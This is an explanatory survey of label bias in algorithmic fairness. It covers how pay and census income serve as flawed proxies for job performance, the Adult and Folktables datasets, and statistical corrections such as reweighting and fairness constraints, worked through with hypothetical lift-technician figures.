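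According to *Tuning Fairness by Balancing Target Labels* (2018), a builder who enforces demographic parity is in effect treating the training labels as wrong. In the example of 200 technicians, the labels were wrong in this way, since both groups had the same number of good technicians and the pay-based labels missed some of B's. A real company would have to check whether its own labels have the same problem.

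Data can occasionally show whether biased labels alone explain a gap in high pay between groups. *How to be fair?* (2024) assumes that the groups have equal shares of good performers and works out when biased labels could have produced the recorded rates. Suppose 30% of group B have high pay, and even among those with the best résumés only 60% do. If good performers in B are equally likely to have high pay whatever their résumé, at least 60% of them must have it, so at most half of group B can be good performers (30% ÷ 60%). If a similar calculation showed that at least 60% of group A must be good performers, biased labels alone could not explain the gap. This check assumes that errors in the label depend only on a person's group and true performance, but errors in pay also vary with factors such as region and occupation.

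Equalising selection rates may not help the right people, even when the labels are biased against their group. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) describes simulations in which demographic parity, which requires equal selection rates, removed all the unfairness caused by a biased label. It worked only because the bias was the same for everyone in the group. The other fairness constraints failed because they relied on the biased label. Real bias can be uneven. In Denmark, it differed between mothers and women without children, so an employer could equalise selection rates for men and women and still undervalue women without children.

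Selection rates also depend on who applies. Fawkes and colleagues cite research on how applicants avoid employers they expect to reject them. If a company has a reputation for turning women away, perhaps only the strongest women will apply. Equal selection rates would then hide a higher standard for women.

### What an age-discrimination audit revealed

In *The Illusion of Fairness*, Sariola, Button and colleagues (2025) tested a common way of making models fairer, using data that let them estimate the amount of discrimination. The data come from an audit study, a field experiment in which researchers send employers fictitious applications and vary one characteristic at random. Neumark, Burn and Button had sent 40,208 résumés to 13,371 job openings in 11 American cities. The jobs were in retail sales, administration, cleaning and security, and the applicants were aged 29 to 31, 49 to 51 or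 64 to 66. The callback rate was 18% lower for the middle group than for the youngest, and 35% lower for the oldest.

After Sariola and colleagues combined the two older groups, the callback rates were about 19% for younger applicants and 14% for older ones. The résumés were comparable by design, so the two rates should have been equal without discrimination. Researchers can't make this inference from ordinary hiring records, because one group of real applicants may be better qualified than the other.

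They trained models to predict callbacks from age, gender, typing speed, knowledge of Spanish and other details, and had each model accept the 16% of applicants with the highest scores. As a fix, they tested equalising base rates, which means changing the training data until both groups have the same share of positive labels. They did this by deleting randomly chosen older applicants who got no callback.

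To judge the models, they also made a repaired set of labels. They used a model to estimate how much being younger changed each applicant's chance of a callback. Using these estimates to choose whose labels to change, they switched some younger applicants from "callback" to "no callback" and the same number of older applicants from "no callback" to "callback", until the two groups had equal callback rates. In the table below, a gap of 4 points means that among applicants labeled "no callback", the model's acceptance rate was 4 percentage points higher for younger applicants than for older ones. These figures are for a random forest, which combines many decision trees.

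| Training data | Labels used for the test | Gap in favour of younger applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | Original | 3.8 points |
| Equalised base rates | Original | −3.1 points |
| Equalised base rates | Repaired | 4.2 points |
| Repaired labels | Repaired | 1.7 points |

Equalising base rates seemed to overcorrect slightly, producing a model that favoured older applicants when tested against the original labels. But the same model favoured younger applicants when tested against the repaired labels, by about as much as the uncorrected model had seemed to. For a neural network, the gap after equalising was 9.5 points.

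The sign changes because repairing the labels changes which of the model's decisions count as mistakes. Under the original labels, accepting an older applicant whom an employer rejected because of age counts as an error in the older applicant's favour, while accepting a younger applicant who got a callback because of age counts as correct. Under the repaired labels, the first decision counts as correct and the second as an error.

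Sariola and colleagues then roughly doubled the discrimination in the data. The equalised random forest had a gap of −3.8 points when measured against the original labels and 13.3 points against the repaired ones. In another version of the data, 90% of younger applicants and 10% of older ones spoke Spanish, which employers liked. The equalised neural network seemed to favour older applicants by 11 points when measured against the original labels, and younger applicants by 27 points against the repaired ones.

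The exact sizes of these gaps are uncertain. An audit shows roughly how many callbacks age affected but not whose, and Sariola and colleagues acknowledge that their choice of which labels to change may introduce new bias. Their written procedure also gives callbacks to the older applicants for whom being younger would have made the smallest difference, but by their explanation, it should choose those for whom it would have made the largest. This may be a misprint. The models could also barely predict callbacks, with AUCs of about 0.58 and 0.59 before any correction. Still, the study shows that the choice of test labels can reverse which group a model appears to favour.

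A callback shows that one employer was interested in one résumé. In an audit, callbacks are good evidence of discrimination at that stage of hiring. They can't show who would have done the job well, because the applicants are fictitious. Even perfectly corrected labels would show only whom employers would have called if they had ignored age.

Nobody can run the same kind of audit on pay, because it would require keeping fictitious technicians on a company's payroll for years. An employer trying to repair pay labels would have to use ordinary records to estimate how many to change, and groups in those records can differ in many ways.

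### Checking what a score predicts

Coston's January 2026 test of discriminant validity compares outcomes instead of groups. It checks whether a score predicts acceptable proxies for success better than it predicts something it should not, such as race.

The tester first converts the scores into probabilities, separately for each outcome, using data set aside for the purpose. If a score of 70 goes with a 60% chance of good grades and a 95% chance of being white, it becomes 60% for one outcome and 95% for the other. Next, the tester calculates a penalty for every person and outcome. A common choice is

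penalty = −log(probability given to what actually happened)

so a confident wrong prediction costs the most. With several acceptable outcomes, the tester ranks the penalties for each person and averages the rank of the forbidden outcome. Shuffling the ranks at random many times shows what average to expect if the score predicted all the outcomes equally well. The score passes if the forbidden outcome has clearly larger penalties than this. If it does not pass, the result is inconclusive, because the score may be at fault or the sample may be too small.

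Coston's admissions example used law school data and a model that predicted, from admission test scores and college grades, whether a student's first-year grades would be above the median. The acceptable outcomes were first-year grades, final grades and passing the bar exam. Compared with these three, gender had the largest penalty for 45.7% of students and the smallest for only 2.4%, so the model passed for gender. Race had the smallest penalty for 91% of students, so the model did not pass for race. Coston also trained a model using a method designed to remove information about race, but it did not pass either.

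The results for race are hard to interpret because 93% of the students were white. After conversion, a score that contained no information would give every student a 93% chance of being white and a 50% chance of above-median grades. The penalty for race would be 0.07 for every white student, while the penalty for grades would be 0.69 for everyone. The score would therefore seem to predict race better than grades for 93% of students. Coston converts the scores separately for each outcome partly to avoid such distortions, but the conversion does not remove them all. The original model's AUC is better evidence against it, because AUC does not depend on how common an outcome is. It was 0.89 for race and only 0.63 for first-year grades.

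When Coston applied the test to COMPAS, the score did not pass for age because the test could not establish that the score predicted rearrest better than it predicted being under 25. The score also narrowly missed passing for race (p = 0.0255, against a threshold of 0.025). Coston adds that passing would not have shown that rearrest is a good measure of crime.

Coston advises developers whose score does not pass to collect more test data before rethinking the task. But the test can be too easy to pass. Suppose the lift company uses passing probation as its acceptable outcome and gender as the forbidden one. If 95% of new technicians pass probation and half are women, even a score with no information would seem to predict probation better than it predicts gender, and with enough data it would pass. The company would do better to choose an acceptable outcome about as common as the forbidden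 one, such as a repair test that half of its technicians pass.

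## Census income data in fairness research

Few researchers who design fairness methods have access to a company's personnel records, so many test their methods on public data. They have most often used a file of American census records in which the label is income.

The UCI Machine Learning Repository's *Adult* dataset (1996) has 48,842 rows, each describing one person. Barry Becker of Silicon Graphics took them from 1994 census data, keeping only people over 16 who worked and had more than $100 of income. The 14 features include age, sex, race, education, marital status, occupation, type of employer, weekly hours, and investment gains and losses. The task is to predict whether a person's income exceeds $50,000 a year.

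The file contains no measure of job performance. It also omits the employer's name and the region, so researchers cannot remove the firm pay premium or regional differences from the label. The incomes are also uncertain because people tend to under-report them in household surveys, as Fabris, Messina and colleagues (2022) point out in *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets*.

### How an income became a hiring decision

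*Retiring Adult* (Ding, Hardt and colleagues, 2021) traces the Adult dataset's first use in fairness research to a 2009 paper by Toon Calders and colleagues, who chose it partly because it recorded sensitive attributes such as sex and race. An influential 2013 paper by Richard Zemel and colleagues also used it, and the main software toolkits for fairness now include it as an example. By 2021 it had appeared in more than 300 papers on fairness. Fabris and colleagues surveyed 558 articles, of which 118 used Adult and 81 used COMPAS, the next most popular dataset.

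Researchers have a reason to keep using a dataset this common, because they can compare new results with old ones. *FairlyUncertain* (2024) includes Adult "for parity with prior work", even though it describes a newer dataset as the improved version.

Fabris and colleagues call the prediction task contrived because predicting income from census answers has little social use. Many papers frame the task as something more practical. *Proxy Non-Discrimination in Data-Driven Systems* (2017) treats an income above $50,000 as an accepted loan application, and *A survey of bias in Machine Learning* (2020) uses the data to imitate credit-risk assessment. But a lender wants to know whether a borrower will repay, and some people with high incomes don't repay their loans.

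*Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (Barach, 2026) treats the same $50,000 line as a hiring decision, with an employer advancing people above it and rejecting people below it. On this reading, the employer advances 30.4% of men and 10.9% of women, a selection-rate ratio of 0.36. The ratio measures an income gap across the whole economy, not the decisions of any actual employer. The paper also counts weekly hours as a "merit" feature, so part-time work makes an applicant look less deserving.

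The income label does suit some purposes. Britain's Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation (CDEI) imagines a company that wants to advertise a premium credit card to high earners. Income is what that company wants to predict, although the census data are old and come from the United States.

### Where the $50,000 line falls

The documentation for Adult describes its source only as the "1994 Census database", which could mean several surveys. Ding and colleagues suspected the annual supplement to the Current Population Survey, a monthly survey of about 60,000 households. To check, they went through Adult's columns one at a time, looking for a survey question that could have produced each. They accepted a question only if every row in Adult had an exact match in the survey on that column and all the columns already identified. This worked for 13 of the 15 columns and very nearly for a fourteenth.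 Their reconstruction has 49,531 rows and, unlike Adult, gives each person's income in dollars.

The median income in 1994 was $26,000. An income of $50,000 was at the 76th percentile for the whole population, the 88th for Black people and the 89th for women. A standard model classified 85% of people correctly overall, 91.4% of Black people and 92.7% of women. A model that always predicted an income below $50,000 would be right for roughly 88% of Black people and 89% of women, so the standard model's higher accuracy for these lower-income groups doesn't show that it works better for them.

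With incomes in dollars, Ding and colleagues could set the threshold for high income anywhere between $6,000 and about $70,000. They retrained their models at each threshold and applied three common fairness methods. Equalising selection rates reduced accuracy much more near $25,000 than near $50,000. With a method that enforces demographic parity during training, the gap between the shares of high-earning men and high-earning women correctly identified changed steadily as the threshold rose. At high thresholds, there were so few high earners that it was hard to tell which method did better. A researcher using only the original file would have seen results at just one threshold.

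The census doesn't measure performance, so these experiments could not show how often the label is wrong. A made-up example can illustrate how often that might happen. Suppose pay follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of $10,000 among good technicians and among poor ones. In group A, good technicians average $55,000 and poor ones $45,000. The company pays group B $5,000 less for the same work.

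| Pay must exceed | Good technicians labelled "low", A | Good technicians labelled "low", B | Poor technicians labelled "high", A | Poor technicians labelled "high", B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $40,000 | 7% | 16% | 69% | 50% |
| $50,000 | 31% | 50% | 31% | 16% |
| $60,000 | 69% | 84% | 7% | 2% |

The pay gap is $5,000 in every row, but the difference between A and B in the share of good technicians the label misses is 9 percentage points at the lowest line, 19 at the middle one and 15 at the highest. A good technician from B who earns $48,000 would have earned $53,000 in A, so the gap changes their label, but it doesn't change the label of one who earns $70,000. It is therefore hard to judge the error in a yes-or-no label from the size of a pay gap without knowing how many people earn close to the line.

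### The replacements, and what people use now

Ding and colleagues also released new datasets and a software package called Folktables. The data come from the American Community Survey, which is compulsory and goes to about 3.5 million households a year. The five tasks are to predict whether someone earns more than $50,000, has a job, has public health insurance, lives at the same address as a year ago, or commutes for more than 20 minutes. Each task has 255 versions, one for each state and Puerto Rico in each year from 2014 to 2018.

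The income task, ACSIncome, covers about 1.6 million people in its 2018 national version. It keeps the $50,000 threshold so that it can replace Adult directly, though about 37% of people were above it in 2018, compared with 24% in 1994. Users can set a different threshold, according to *ACSIncome*, a guide from the fairness toolkit Fairlearn.

In the new data, results could vary considerably by state. Equalising selection rates between Black and white people reduced accuracy by less than 1 percentage point in some states and by nearly 5 in others. A model that met demographic parity in one state could fail it in another. The racial gap in identifying high earners was also no smaller in the newer, larger data. The model correctly identified 58.0% of white high earners and 46.5% of Black ones in the 1994 reconstruction, compared with 66.5% and 51.7% in the 2018 data.

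ACSIncome is a better benchmark than Adult, but its label is still income, so it is no better as a measure of job performance.

Fairness researchers still use the Adult dataset. Nepomuceno and Petrillo (2025), in *A Systematic Mapping on Software Fairness*, found it in 48 of 95 studies, ahead of a German credit dataset (37) and COMPAS (30). Their count combines earlier years with studies up to September 2025, so it cannot show whether Adult is becoming less popular. There appears to be no count for 2026 alone, but new papers continue to use the dataset. *LLMs Are Not a Silver Bullet* (2026), from April, lists income prediction among "fairness-critical decision domains", and *FairSplit* (2026), from October, tests a new method on Adult. In November, *Beyond Robust Algorithmic Recourse* (2026) used it as one of 36 datasets.

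Other researchers have switched from Adult to Folktables, at least partly. *Training Fair Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) uses the Folktables tasks, and *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026) uses Folktables in place of Adult. *Where to Intervene?* (2026) uses both Adult and ACSIncome, and changes the income threshold in ACSIncome to the median, about $38,000.

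### A simulation in which salary is merit

Income is the original prediction target in the Adult dataset, but *Mitigating Bias in Set Selection with Noisy Protected Attributes* (Mehrotra and Celis, 2021) uses income as the value of a job candidate. The paper studies an online hiring platform that is meant to show recruiters a racially balanced list but must infer candidates' race from information such as their last names.

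Each candidate i has a utility, wᵢ, which is the value they add to the list. The platform chooses n people so as to maximise

Σ wᵢxᵢ

where xᵢ is 1 for a candidate it chooses and 0 for anyone else, while keeping the number from each race within set limits. Since race is uncertain, the method applies the limits to expected numbers. A candidate with a 70% chance of being Black counts as 0.7 of a Black candidate.

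For one test, Mehrotra and Celis drew 1,000 last names from the 2010 census, with common names more likely to be drawn. They assigned each candidate a race at random, based on the racial make-up of people with that name. They then drew the candidate's utility from the 2018 incomes of American families of that race. They call this utility "previous-salary", although a family's income can include two people's earnings. The platform had to choose 100 candidates, ideally 25 from each of four races.

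They scored balance from 0 to 1 (most balanced). Choosing the candidates with the highest incomes scored 0.28. A method that treated each candidate's most likely race as certain scored 0.79, and their own method scored 0.89. Balancing the selection reduced total utility by up to 33%. Choosing by income alone gave some races only about 7% of the places, so equal numbers meant choosing roughly four times as many people from those races.

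This design assumes that a candidate with $120,000 is worth exactly twice as much as one with $60,000, and that the whole difference in income between races reflects a difference in how good the candidates are. Nothing else about a candidate affects the draw. In another simulation in the same paper, Black candidates have lower utilities, but Mehrotra and Celis call that difference unfair and mention biased evaluators and structural oppression as possible causes. The same causes could explain the income gap, yet the 33% figure is based on treating that gap as a real difference in merit.

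### Can the data still compare algorithms?

A common defence, which works for some claims, is that the income label need not be a valid proxy because researchers use the data only to compare algorithms. Ding and colleagues say that they use census data to study algorithms, not inequality.

Census income data is suitable for testing the run time of Mehrotra and Celis's algorithm, which is fast whether the candidates' values w are salaries, test scores or random numbers. Finding the best balanced list exactly is NP-hard, meaning no fast method is known for every case. Their algorithm first chooses fractions of people, which makes the problem easy, and then rounds up. With p races, at most p candidates end up as fractions, so rounding adds at most p people to the list.

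Their main theorem also holds for any utilities that are not negative. With a probability of at least

1 − 4p × e^(−δ²n/3)

the list has at least as much total utility as the best list that meets the limits exactly, and misses those limits by no more than p + 2δn people. The user can pick any δ between 0 and 1. For 10,000 places, four races and δ = 0.05, the probability is at least 99.6% and the largest miss is 1,004 places. For 100 places, as in the simulation, the theorem promises nothing useful, because any guarantee at all allows misses of more than 60 places. The simulation is therefore informative about balance in short lists, and balance is a count of people by race, which does not depend on what salary means.

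Barach's audit remains valid for a similar reason. It replaces a person's sex, race and age group with those of the group that does better, runs the model again and checks whether the decision changes. This can show that a model relies on sex even if its training label was meaningless, but it can't show whether the new decision is the right one.

Claims that one method is better than another are less secure. Mehrotra and Celis found that their method kept more utility than the alternatives at the same level of balance. This result is sound for these incomes, but whether it holds for job performance depends on how similar the two kinds of data are. Simson, Fabris and colleagues (2025), in *Bias Begins with Data*, compared seven fairness methods across 136 combinations of datasets and sensitive attributes. The rankings varied considerably, and no method was consistently the best. Better results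 on Adult are therefore weak evidence that a method will do better on an employer's records, even if the only aim is to compare algorithms.

The defence fails for claims about how much fairness reduces accuracy. *Penalizing Unfairness in Binary Classification* (2017) reports that making predictions fairer reduced accuracy more on Adult than on the other datasets it tested. Accuracy here means correctly predicting who earns more than $50,000. If incomes understate one group's work, some of the lost accuracy had come from matching incorrect labels.

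The lift company with 1,000 applicants pays group B 0.4 too little, although the two groups perform equally well. If it hires the 100 people with the highest pay, their average pay is 2.31 and their average performance is 1.23, on the scale used earlier. If it hires the best-paid 10% of each group instead, average pay falls to 2.28 but average performance rises to 1.24. A researcher who treated pay as merit would report that hiring more fairly led to slightly worse hires, when they actually performed slightly better.

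Selecting equal numbers from each race can weaken the list when the groups differ in size. If one race made up 5% of the 1,000 candidates in the simulation, 25 of its 50 members would get a place, and the list would be weaker than the best possible one even if every race were equally good. This may account for some of the 33%, but family incomes don't measure how much job performance an employer would lose.

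## Ways to correct or replace a biased label

Hiring the best-paid 10% of each group gave the lift company slightly better hires because the two groups performed equally well. A real company would not know this and could not find out from its payroll. Suppose it has records of 200 technicians from group A and 200 from group B, and half of each group have strong résumés.

| | High pay in A | High pay in B |
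|---|---|---|
| 100 with strong résumés | 90 | 45 |
| 100 with weak résumés | 10 | 5 |

One explanation is that 100 technicians in each group do good work, but the company underpays half of the good ones in group B. Another is that pay accurately reflects performance, and only 50 people in group B do good work. Both fit the table exactly, so no one can tell from pay and résumés which is true. Statisticians call this an identification problem. A new applicant from group B with a strong résumé has a 90% chance of doing good work under the first explanation and a 45% chance under the second.

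Ceccon and colleagues tried to detect label bias from recorded data alone, by checking whether a model separates positive from negative labels less well in one group. Their measure rose on most datasets when they added errors to the labels, but barely changed on COMPAS. They acknowledge that errors in the data may be impossible to distinguish from real differences between groups. Every correction therefore needs either evidence beyond payroll data or an assumption about what fair labels would look like.

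### Testing a sample of technicians

The most direct evidence of job performance is a work sample. The lift company could pick technicians at random, have each repair the same fault, and ask examiners to score the repairs without knowing who did them. A few hundred scores are too few to train a model on thousands of résumé details, but they may be enough to estimate how much pay overstates or understates each group's performance.

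Suppose performance and the random error in pay each have a standard deviation of $10,000, and the company underpays group B by $4,000. It tests the performance of 100 people from each group and compares the pay of those with the same score. Even if the test is perfectly accurate, the estimated underpayment has a margin of error of about $2,800. Testing 400 people from each group halves the margin. The company can then add the estimate to group B's pay in the training data.

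With a yes-or-no label, the company needs to know what share of good technicians have low pay. If it tests 100 people from group B and finds that 25 of the 50 good ones have low pay, the estimate is 50%, but the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 36% to 64%. A rough figure is still useful. In *ProbLog4Fairness*, Adriaensen, Van Praet and colleagues (2025) set the true error rate in simulated data at 30% and trained models that assumed different rates. Accuracy was highest when the assumed rate was correct, and small errors in that rate made little difference.

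Errors in pay also vary between branches, and few branches have enough technicians for a precise estimate. A hierarchical model therefore combines each branch's own figure with the average for all branches. Suppose 25 technicians at one branch take the test and seem underpaid by $9,000, with a standard error of $2,000, while the average across branches is $4,000. If the true underpayment also varies between branches by about $2,000, the model's estimate for that branch is $6,500, halfway between its own figure and the average. *Hierarchical Bayesian Models to Mitigate Systematic Disparities in Prediction with Proxy Outcomes* (2024) applies models of this family to proxy labels.

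A one-day test can't show whether repairs last, and testing only current staff leaves out everyone the company rejected. Paying a random sample of applicants to take the test would fix the second problem, but it would cost more.

The test also can't show why pay and performance differ. *A Causal Perspective on Label Bias* sets out the causal conditions under which a proxy label differs systematically between groups, and some of these can be tested by experiment. The company could, for example, give managers written records of technicians' work, assign the names at random, and ask what raise each person deserves. A gap in the suggested raises between groups would show that managers treat them differently, but the experiment wouldn't measure the effect of earlier promotions or of working at a low-paying branch.

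### Combining labels or choosing among them

A company that can't run tests may still have several imperfect labels, such as pay, supervisor ratings and counts of repairs. Ceccon and colleagues advise developers to look for several labels and choose carefully among them.

Averaging two labels reduces random error but doesn't remove a bias they share. Suppose pay and ratings each equal performance plus an independent random error that varies as much as performance does. Each label has a correlation of 0.71 with performance, and their average has a correlation of 0.82. If both labels understate group B's performance by 0.4 standard deviations, the average does too, and the bias affects hiring more because there is less random error. Hiring the top 10% by the average selects 12.8% of group A and 7.2% of group B, compared with 12.4% and 7.6% by pay alone.

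Having several supervisors rate the same people runs into a similar limit. Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, divide a human label into parts. Applied to job ratings, their formula would be

rating = true performance + error that all raters make about this person + this rater's habits + momentary error

Comparing supervisors shows who is lenient, and repeated ratings show how much a tired supervisor's opinion changes from day to day. But ratings alone cannot separate an error that all raters make from true performance. (Chew and colleagues tested their model on a language task, not on job ratings.)

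Sometimes several labels are defensible and none is clearly best. An employer hiring salespeople could predict their sales, how well they work with colleagues, or whether customers enjoy dealing with them. Watson-Daniels, Barocas and colleagues (2023), in *Multi-Target Multiplicity*, developed a way to find out how much this choice matters. They train one model for each label, put the predictions on a common scale, and combine them:

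score = w₁ × prediction for label 1 + w₂ × prediction for label 2 + …

The weights are zero or more and add up to 1. For each person, software finds the highest and lowest rank that any set of weights could produce. If someone makes the shortlist under some weights but not others, the decision depends on the choice of label.

Watson-Daniels and colleagues tried this on the synthetic version of the hospital data, with the three labels that Obermeyer and colleagues had compared. Changing the weights could change the decision for nearly 5% of patients, compared with about 1% to 2% when switching between models that predicted a single label almost equally well. The weights that selected the most Black patients were 95% on chronic conditions, 5% on total costs and zero on avoidable costs, and the resulting score still captured each outcome reasonably well.

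The same search identifies people who are selected whatever the weights. When the researchers selected the top 10% of patients, more than half were the same under every set of weights. An employer could interview such applicants with some confidence and look more closely at the rest. But changing the weights won't help a group if every label understates its performance. Choosing weights for their effect on one group's selection rate is also a value judgement, since the data don't show which weights best measure success.

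### Adjusting pay before training

If pay is the only label, the builder can try to remove the parts of it that have little to do with performance. Eva and Finn, for example, are both lift technicians. Pay in Eva's region is 10% below the national average, and her employer pays everyone 5% less than the going rate. Pay in Finn's region is 5% above average, and his employer pays 8% more than the going rate.

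| | Eva | Finn |
|---|---|---|
| Annual pay | $46,800 | $74,880 |
| Weekly hours | 30 | 40 |
| Pay per hour | $30.00 | $36.00 |
| After removing the regional difference | $33.33 | $34.29 |
| After also removing the firm pay premium | $35.09 | $31.75 |

Finn earns 60% more a year, but after the adjustments Eva is about 11% ahead.

The firm pay premium is easy to get wrong. Suppose an employer's technicians earn 20% above the going rate, but technicians who join from other firms gain only 8%. The other 12% probably reflects the technicians' greater skill, and a model builder who subtracted the whole 20% would remove that part too. Estimating the premium properly requires records of people changing jobs across many firms, which a single employer doesn't have.

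Adjusting for occupation is riskier still, because employers promote people partly for doing good work. Suppose 50 of a company's 100 men and 50 of its 100 women do excellent work. The company promotes all 50 of these men to senior technician but only 25 of these women. It pays senior technicians $75,000 and everyone else $60,000, so men average $67,500 and women $63,750. If the builder subtracts the average pay for each job, everybody's adjusted pay is zero. This removes the gap between men and women, along with all the information about who does excellent work. An auditor who saw only the adjusted figures also couldn't tell that the company had failed to promote 25 women who do excellent work.

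Medoff and Abraham found that employers pay a little more for good work within the same job, so income adjusted for job level would still carry some information about performance. But at the retail chain that Benson and colleagues studied, this adjustment would have removed most of the gender pay gap whether or not the promotions were fair.

The builder therefore has to decide how much of each pay difference between jobs reflects skill. As a precaution, the builder can train the model on pay with and without the adjustment for occupation and see which applicants' results change.

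### Reweighting the training data

Statistical corrections rely on an assumption about the errors in the label instead of a performance test. In the example of the 400 technicians, suppose the company underpays half of the good ones in group B but doesn't know it. A model trained on pay, with group as an input, gives group B's strong résumés a score of 45%. If the company accepts only people who score above 50%, it rejects all of group B.

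The simplest fix is to train only on group A, whose labels are correct, and apply the result to everyone. Blum and Stangl (2019), in *Recovering from Biased Data*, note that concerns about biased data "fade away" if the same rule is best for both groups. Ceccon and colleagues found some support for this fix. When 20% of the disadvantaged group's positive labels were wrong, leaving that group out of the training data narrowed the gap in detection rates in six of eight tests, though usually by too little to rule out chance. The fix fails if the same résumé means different things in the two groups. For example, a year without work may usually mean parental leave in one group and unemployment in the other.

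Reweighting keeps everyone in the data but makes some people count for more. Jiang and Nachum (2019), in *Identifying and Correcting Label Bias in Machine Learning*, start from two assumptions. The correct labels would satisfy a fairness rule that the builder has chosen, such as equal shares of good performers in each group. And the recorded labels are as close to the correct ones as they can be, given the amount of bias. It follows that, under this rule, the bias has divided the odds of a good label by the same factor for everyone in group B. The builder finds the factor by trial:

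1. Train the model with equal weights.
2. Compare the share of good performers it predicts in group B with the share it predicts overall.
3. If group B's share is too low, raise the weight of its high-paid members and lower the weight of its low-paid ones.
4. Retrain, and repeat until the shares match.

For the 400 technicians, this process stops when each high-paid member of group B counts about 4.8 times as much as each low-paid one.

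| Group B's scores | Strong résumé | Weak résumé |
|---|---|---|
| True chance of good work | 90% | 10% |
| Model trained on pay | 45% | 5% |
| After reweighting | 80% | 20% |

The company now accepts group B's strong applicants. Their scores are still too low, because underpaying half of the good technicians does not change everyone's odds by the same factor. If the company had only a few openings, group A applicants with equally strong résumés, who score 90%, would get them all.

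Jiang and Nachum checked their reweighting method against correct labels in only one experiment, on images of handwritten digits. They changed 20% of the training labels to "2" and required 2s to make up 10% of the model's predictions. Accuracy rose from 88.2% to 96.2%, compared with 97.9% for a model trained on correct labels. The 10% figure came from outside the biased labels, and the lift company has no equivalent. On the Adult income data, reweighting for demographic parity nearly eliminated the gap in selection rates but raised the error rate, measured against recorded income, from 14.2% to 16.5%.

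Reweighting can also miss the bias altogether. An example from Blum and Stangl can be adapted to the lift company. Suppose a quarter of the technicians in each group do good work. Group B has 100 good technicians, half of them underpaid, and 300 poor ones, 200 of whom have left and are no longer on record. Of the 200 people still on record, 50 have high pay. This is 25%, the same share as in group A, so reweighting changes nothing.

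### Allowing for known error rates

A builder who has estimated the error rates, perhaps from a work sample, can use them in training. Let q be the model's estimate that someone does good work, m the share of good technicians whom the company records as low-paid, and f the share of poor ones it records as high-paid. Then

chance of high pay = (1 − m) × q + f × (1 − q)

*How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?* (Sharma and Deshpande, 2023) uses this formula for errors that differ between groups. During training, the software converts each q into a chance of high pay and compares that with the recorded pay. After training, the company ranks applicants by q.

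In group B, m is 50% and f is zero. Workers with strong résumés have a 45% chance of high pay, so their q is 45% ÷ 0.5, or 90%. For workers with weak résumés, q is 10%. Both values are exactly right. If the builder wrongly believed that m was 30%, they would be 64% and 7%. The formula also assumes that errors depend only on group and true performance. If underpayment is worse at some branches, the builder needs a separate m for each branch.

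The identification problem also prevents the model from learning m and f from the same pay data. Adriaensen and colleagues explain that many combinations of model and error rates would fit the data equally well, and some of those models would be biased.

Researchers compared a correction of this kind with other fairness methods on records of 856 students. Annotators primed to be biased against boys had guessed which students would pass an exam. The correction predicted the real exam results better than the other methods and came closer to the true gap between boys and girls, although the other methods looked better when judged by the biased guesses. In simulated data where the groups really differed, the other methods wrongly forced the gap to zero, while the correction kept it. But the researchers had given their method the error rates. Even so, it did better on the student data when they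 set it to ignore wrongly predicted passes, possibly because only 149 students had failed, too few for a good estimate.

### When a fairness constraint finds the best model

Blum and Stangl proved that a builder can sometimes find the best model without knowing the labels' error rates. The builder considers only models that satisfy equal opportunity and picks the one with the fewest errors according to the biased labels. Equal opportunity requires a model to accept the same share of good performers from each group, and here the builder has to count high-paid technicians as the good performers.

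| Whom the model accepts | Errors in A, judged by pay | Errors in B, judged by pay | Total | Satisfies equal opportunity? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong résumés from A, nobody from B | 20 | 50 | 70 | No |
| Strong résumés from both groups | 20 | 60 | 80 | Yes |
| Nobody | 100 | 50 | 150 | Yes |
| Everybody | 100 | 150 | 250 | Yes |

Without the constraint, the company would reject all of group B, since that gives the fewest errors. With it, the company accepts strong résumés from both groups, which is the best policy for actual performance.

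The general proof follows the same lines. If underpayment hits good technicians at random, the best model still accepts equal shares of the high-paid people in each group, so it satisfies the constraint. Blum and Stangl then show that its only serious rivals are accepting everybody and accepting nobody. When mislabelling is the only problem, the best model beats both if

(1 − r)(1 − 2e) + r × [(1 − e)(1 − 2m) − e] > 0

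where r is group B's share of the data and e is how often the best model is wrong about performance. For the 400 technicians, r is 0.5, e is 0.1 and m is 0.5, so the expression equals 0.35.

Real résumés are less informative than this. If they explain a quarter of the variation in performance, as in an earlier example, even the best model misjudges who is above average about a third of the time, which makes the expression zero. If résumés were any less informative, rejecting everyone would produce fewer errors than the best model.

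The theorem also assumes that the best model accepts the same share of each group and is equally accurate for both. If only 60 of group B's 200 technicians had strong résumés, the best model would accept 54 of the group's 68 good technicians, or 79%, compared with 90% in group A. The constraint would rule out that model even if every label were correct. It would also rule out the best model if the label errors were uneven. For example, if the company underpaid only the good technicians with strong résumés, the best model would accept 82% of group B's high-paid people.

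The choice of constraint matters too. Error-rate parity fails here because it also requires equal acceptance rates among low-paid people, and the best model accepts 10% of those in group A and 37% in group B. The best model does satisfy demographic parity in this example, since it accepts half of each group, although Blum and Stangl say that this constraint is also inadequate. Sharma and Deshpande worked out the exact conditions under which demographic parity finds the best model. They also extended the original theorem to cases where the model is wrong more often about some people than others.

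*A Sandbox Tool to Bias(Stress)-Test Fairness Algorithms* (2022) tested a related result by Blum and Stangl, in which good performers from one group are missing from the data and the constraint is error-rate parity. Even with a simple seven-parameter model, the constrained version agreed with the best model on only 84% of cases after training on 300 examples. Agreement rose to 94% with 3,000 examples and 98% with 30,000. With 3,000 examples, the uncorrected model did better than the constrained one unless more than a fifth of the good performers were missing. When the true share of good performers was 80% in the larger group and 50% in the smaller one, agreement in the smaller group fell to 42%, below the 50% expected from random guessing.

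### Deciding what to correct

Even when performance is measured perfectly, the builder has to make a moral choice about what to predict. If a lift repair company has always given group B less training, group B may do worse work. A fair repair test would record this accurately, and a model trained on the results would reproduce it. Adriaensen and colleagues call this historical bias, and describe how a builder could instead predict what would happen in a world without the discrimination. An employer that needs someone to repair lifts unsupervised next week has good reason to want a prediction of how applicants would perform now. One that trains its own technicians for a year may be better served by a prediction that removes the effects of discrimination.

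## What employment law asks of the measure of success

An American employer may have to defend its choice of label in court. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, the main federal law against job discrimination, covers race, color, religion, sex and national origin. It prohibits both disparate treatment, which is treating people differently because of their group, and disparate impact, which is using a method that looks neutral but rejects one group more often, without a sufficient business reason. If an employer used a model trained on pay, without group membership as an input, a claim against it would normally be for disparate impact.

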